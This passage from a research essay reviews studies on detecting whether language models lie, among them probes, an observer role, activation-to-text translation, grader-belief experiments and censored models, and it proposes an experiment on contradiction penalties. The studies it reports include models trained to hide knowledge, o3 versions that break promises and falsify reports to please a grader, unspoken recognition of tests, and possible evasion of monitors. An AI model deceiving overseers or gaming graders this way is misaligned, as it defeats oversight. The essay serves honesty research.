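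Simply asking worked better for a large model, Qwen3-235B, which reached 0.98 to 0.99 when asked about its own lies. But a contradiction penalty could spoil this method, because an overseer can compare the answer to "Did you lie?" with the model's other answers, and a model that says "yes" has contradicted itself.

### Reading internal activity

A model that knows its answer is false may still represent the correct answer in its internal activity. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) built an early test of this idea in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*. They trained models to answer correctly when the name Alice appeared in the prompt and to make a particular mistake when the name Bob appeared. On addition problems, for example, a model given Bob's name approved a sum only if its first digit was one too high. They repeated this with eight base models and 12 sets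 of questions.

The researchers then trained probes on the models' activity in Alice's contexts and applied them in Bob's. The best method recovered 89% of the gap between truthful and untruthful contexts. This figure is a share of the distance between two AUROC scores, not an accuracy. The lower score is for a probe that learned Bob's wrong answers, and the higher is for one that learned the right answers in Alice's contexts. In a harder test, they trained the probe only on Alice's easy questions and tested it on Bob's hard ones. The two scores were then 0.53 and 0.87, and the best probe reached 0.79, about 75% of the way from the lower score to the higher.

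Developers who use a contradiction penalty face a situation like that harder test. They could train a probe on questions whose answers they have verified and apply it to questions they can't check. The probe's output should usually match an honest model's answers, but differ from those of a model that gives coherent false answers while still representing the truth internally.

Mallen and colleagues also point out that in Alice's contexts, the correct answer is the one the model is about to give, so a probe might learn to predict either. Probes on the later layers sometimes predicted the model's wrong answers in Bob's contexts. A probe trained on verified questions could likewise learn to predict what the model will say, and would then mark a false story as true. The quirky models' training also favored keeping their knowledge, since they still needed it whenever Alice's name appeared. Training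 that rewards the same false answer in every context puts less pressure on a model to keep representing the truth.

#### A second role inside the same model

*Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) tries to make more use of what the model knows about itself. It gives Alibaba's Qwen3.6-27B a separate "observer" role that answers questions about the assistant in the third person. Both roles use the same network, so the observer can draw on computation behind the assistant's answer that an outside reader can't see.

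In the first stage of training, the observer learns to predict facts about the assistant's next response and to explain responses shaped by a hidden instruction, such as to talk like a pirate. In the second stage, it learns to reason before it answers. It might predict how likely the assistant is to behave in a certain way after a change to the prompt, and it earns more reward the closer its prediction is to the frequency in actual samples. Throughout both stages, a further training step keeps the assistant close to its original behaviour.

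The researchers tested the observer on five kinds of misconduct it hadn't trained on, including sycophancy, lying under pressure and false claims to have run code. The table gives each method's average AUROC when it answered without reasoning first.

| Method | Average AUROC |
|---|---|
| Observer | 0.907 |
| The same training, applied to the assistant | 0.877 |
| General honesty training | 0.864 |
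| A more capable outside model reading the transcript | 0.828 |
| A decoder that translates the assistant's activity | 0.796 |
| Asking the assistant | 0.776 |
| Two larger models with the observer's training data | 0.684 and 0.647 |

The last row is the best evidence that access to the assistant's network matters, because the models in that row were trained on the same examples. When the observer reasoned first, its score fell to 0.823, about the same as the score of an outside model that also reasoned. The study covers one model, and its test for cheating on code has only 40 items.

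It also leaves open whether the observer reads the assistant's internal state or only predicts its behaviour. This matters a great deal for a contradiction penalty. If a coding agent says in every context that the bug is fixed, the most accurate prediction is that it will say so again, and an observer that had learned only to predict behaviour might report just that. In the tests of sycophancy and lying under pressure, the assistant revealed its dishonesty by changing its answer, which a fully coherent model wouldn't do. The test with invented code runs is closer to what developers need, because the claim is false whatever the assistant says elsewhere. In that test, the observer did about as well as the best alternative.

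Training the observer also changed the assistant. Asking the assistant directly became much more effective, and the AUROC of this method rose from 0.776 to 0.892. Since the two roles affect each other, the paper advises against using the observer's reports to reward the assistant, which could learn to evade the observer. Developers using an observer to check the effects of a contradiction penalty would have to keep its reports out of the reward.

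#### Translating activity into text

Another approach turns a model's internal activity into ordinary sentences. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train two copies of a model together. One describes a pattern of activity in words, and the other tries to rebuild the pattern from the description. The reward increases as the rebuilt pattern gets closer to the original.

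The method has already revealed things that a model didn't mention. In one test, Claude Opus 4.6 refused to blackmail an engineer who planned to shut it down. Nothing it wrote suggested that it suspected a test, but the translations of its activity included phrases such as "safety evaluation context". The Decoder's *AI safety tests have a new problem* reports that the translations showed the model recognizing a test more than 5% of the time in 10 of 16 evaluations, though it seldom said so in most of them. Detecting this recognition is useful because a model that reports honestly only when it suspects a test would pass many of the other checks.

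But the training rewards descriptions that allow the pattern to be rebuilt, and doesn't directly require them to be true. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the descriptions became more informative during training, and confirmed their case studies with other methods. Developers would need the same kind of confirmation before trusting a translation over the model's answer to a question that nobody can check.

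In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) argues that it has become more urgent for Anthropic to improve, evaluate and deploy methods that read a model's internal activity directly. Newer models can do more of their thinking without writing it down, so their outputs may reveal less. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without spelling out its reasoning. For now, a translation of internal activity that contradicts a model's answer is a good reason to investigate, but agreement is only weak evidence that the model is honest.

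### Changing what the model thinks earns reward

An honest model and one that says whatever earns reward behave alike as long as honesty earns reward. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) separates them by changing what a model believes about its grader, the automated process that scores its work. Two copies of the model are trained on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. One copy learns that the grader rewards one behaviour and the developer wants the opposite, while the other learns the reverse. If each copy does what it thinks the grader rewards, the grader's approval is driving its behaviour.

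Telling the model about the grader in the prompt wouldn't work as well, because capable models often recognize such statements as a test. The conflict with the developer also matters, because in early trials with only one set of wishes, models assumed that whoever they were trained to please would want the same thing.

The researchers checked the method on three models they had trained, one to please a grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. The tests used harmless choices of programming style, such as whether to build a list with a loop or in a single expression. In one comparison, the model trained to please graders chose the single expression 81 percentage points more often when the grader preferred it and users didn't than when users preferred it and the grader didn't. The method identified the right authority in nearly all the tests. The main exception was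 the model trained to please users, which leaned slightly towards the grader on three of four tests.

They then studied versions of OpenAI's o3 saved during a training run meant to improve capability, with no safety training. In the honesty test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool, and then needed the tool to finish its task.

| Version of o3 | Broke its promise when the grader wanted the task done and leadership wanted honesty | Broke its promise when the grader wanted honesty and leadership wanted the task done |
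|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The odds of breaking the promise were about 68 times higher in the first condition than in the second for the late version, and about twice as high for the early version. The 87% was close to the late version's rate before it read any documents, so the new belief that the grader rewarded honesty had the largest effect. A second test, in which the model could falsify regulatory reports, gave a similar pattern. OpenAI did not release these versions of o3, and the invented documents may have affected the two copies in ways the researchers did not intend.

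Comparing a model's answers under pressure with its neutral answers cannot catch a model that tells the same false story everywhere, but training two copies of it on different documents might. Developers could train one copy of the coding agent on documents in which the grader rewards reports of success, and the other on documents in which it rewards admissions of failure. If the agent were honest, both copies would describe their repairs the same way. If it had adopted its story to please the grader, the second copy would start admitting failures, which would show that the agent had known about them.

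The method would miss a falsehood that had become a fixed habit, because both copies would keep it. To catch a human simulator, developers could instead vary what the agent believes about the overseer's information, such as whether the overseer reads the test files. A simulator would have to change its report when that belief changed, which an honest agent would have no reason to do.

### Hidden answers and planted knowledge

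In the tests so far, researchers have to infer what the model knows. They can avoid some of this uncertainty by training the knowledge into the model themselves. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained models to use a fact while denying that they knew it. One model wrote replies that fitted a female user but denied knowing the user's gender. The replies show that the model has the information, whereas a model that honestly denied knowing it would have nothing to reveal. The researchers also know the right answer to every question about the secret. The most reliable way to bring it out was to write the start of a reply and let the model continue.

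Wang and colleagues went further and let no method learn from the right answers in the test settings. They also looked for signs that their password-locked mathematics model could recognize its own wrong answers. When they showed the model its solutions, still without the password, and asked whether they contained false statements, its judgements had an AUROC of 0.87. When they had it write the user's next message, the simulated user objected to 77% of the wrong solutions, but also to 40% of the right ones.

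Across all five settings, asking a model to judge its own statements gave an average AUROC of 0.82, and the best method, which used a model with general honesty training as the judge, reached 0.88. Wang and colleagues note that they trained some of the models to lie, but not to defend their lies coherently across different contexts, including when asked to judge their own statements. A contradiction penalty could train a model to do this, so the 0.82 may overstate how well self-judgement would work on a model trained with one.

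Models with artificial faults may also be easier to catch than models that learned to mislead in ordinary training. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński et al., 2026) studied Chinese models that developers had trained to censor political subjects, such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests. The researchers used GPT-5.2 to generate 960 questions, then chose 90 from those that one of the Chinese models answered least accurately. They also collected more than 1,500 facts that good answers could include from an uncensored model, GPT-4.1-mini. They kept a fact only if it appeared in at least 3 of GPT-4.1-mini's 20 answers to the question and another model confirmed it.

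In ten ordinary answers to each question, the smaller of two Qwen3 models revealed 26% of the facts about censored subjects. After training on examples of honesty about unrelated subjects, it revealed 73%. The training data contained nothing about the censored subjects, so the model must have learned these facts earlier. Training on ordinary conversations also helped, perhaps because it weakened the censorship, so a greater tendency to be honest doesn't explain the whole gain. None of the methods removed every falsehood.

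The models judged their own censored answers almost as well as GPT-4.1-mini did when the researchers presented those answers as another model's work. Asking for a confession was less reliable, and the smaller model confessed more often after truthful answers than after untruthful ones. Developers who use a contradiction penalty might therefore learn more by showing the model its own answers as if another model had written them, unless the overseer had already used such questions in training.

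Casademunt and colleagues chose questions that the models usually answered falsely but sometimes answered truthfully, partly because an occasional true answer shows that the model has the knowledge. Training with a contradiction penalty would tend to remove those true answers. Researchers who tested the model only after this training would find consistent false answers and no sign that it ever had the knowledge, so they need to establish what knowledge it has before the training begins.

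### A decisive experiment

No published study has combined these elements. Christiano's French experiment would have held back one kind of question and had experts grade the answers. That would measure accuracy, but a test of honesty also needs questions on which the truth, the model's belief and the overseer's opinion are all different.

Researchers could create such questions with an invented software library. Suppose its developers removed a function in version 5. The researchers train a model on documents saying this happened in version 4, and they tell both the overseer and the raters who set the task score that it happened in version 3. The model can then gain by agreeing with the raters. If someone asks when the function was removed, "version 5" is the accurate answer, "version 4" is the honest one, and "version 3" is the one that matches what the overseer was told.

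The researchers can then check what the model believes by looking at the programs it writes. A model that believes the function was removed in version 4 will use it in a program for version 3 and avoid it in a program for version 4. The researchers ask for both programs before and after training, but never reward them or show them to the overseer.

| Answer after training | Program for version 3 | Program for version 4 | Interpretation |
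|---|---|---|---|
| Version 4 | Uses the function | Avoids it | Honest but inaccurate |
| Version 3 | Uses the function | Avoids it | Dishonest: the model repeats the overseer's opinion |
| Version 3 | Avoids it | Avoids it | Honest, but training has changed the belief |
| Version 5 | Uses the function | Avoids it | Accurate but dishonest |
| "It varies" | Uses the function | Avoids it | Evasive |

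All five models could pass every contradiction check. The researchers would need several hundred planted facts of this kind, and before training starts they should drop any that the model doesn't act on.

They would also give the model real programs to repair and run a hidden test on each repair. They would keep the results from the overseer and the raters and leave them out of the reward. These repair tasks are the held-back verified questions, and they show whether any gain in honesty extends to the model's reports about its own work.

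The researchers would then train five groups of models from the same starting point:

- with the task score alone
- with the task score and the contradiction penalty
- with the task score and a reward for verified answers to other questions
- with the task score, the penalty and the verified answers
- with the task score and the same number of flags, placed at random

The random flags matter because almost any further training can change how a model answers. Africa and Mani, for example, found that plain self-training reduced some faults. Comparing the second group with the fourth would show how much the penalty depends on verified answers.

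At the end, the researchers would report four figures for each group. Consistency is the share of answer pairs that don't conflict, as judged by a new overseer on new questions. Accuracy is the share of answers that match the facts, and honesty is the share that match the belief revealed by the model's programs. The fourth figure is the number of evasive answers, which they should count separately because MASK's honesty score rises when a model says less. To tell an honesty rate of 70% from one of 80% by the usual statistical standards, they would need about 290 questions per group. They would also need several training runs per group, because runs with identical settings can end very differently.

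If the penalty raises consistency from 70% to 95% but honesty only from 60% to 62%, the model has mostly learned to agree with itself. If honesty instead rises to 85% while the rate of evasive answers stays the same, and random flags don't have this effect, the penalty has made the model more honest on these questions. The model might still be honest only because it expects honesty to earn reward. To find out, the researchers could apply the method of Højmark and colleagues to the trained model, teaching one copy that graders now reward agreement with the overseer and another that they reward candour. Both copies of an honest model would answer "version 4".
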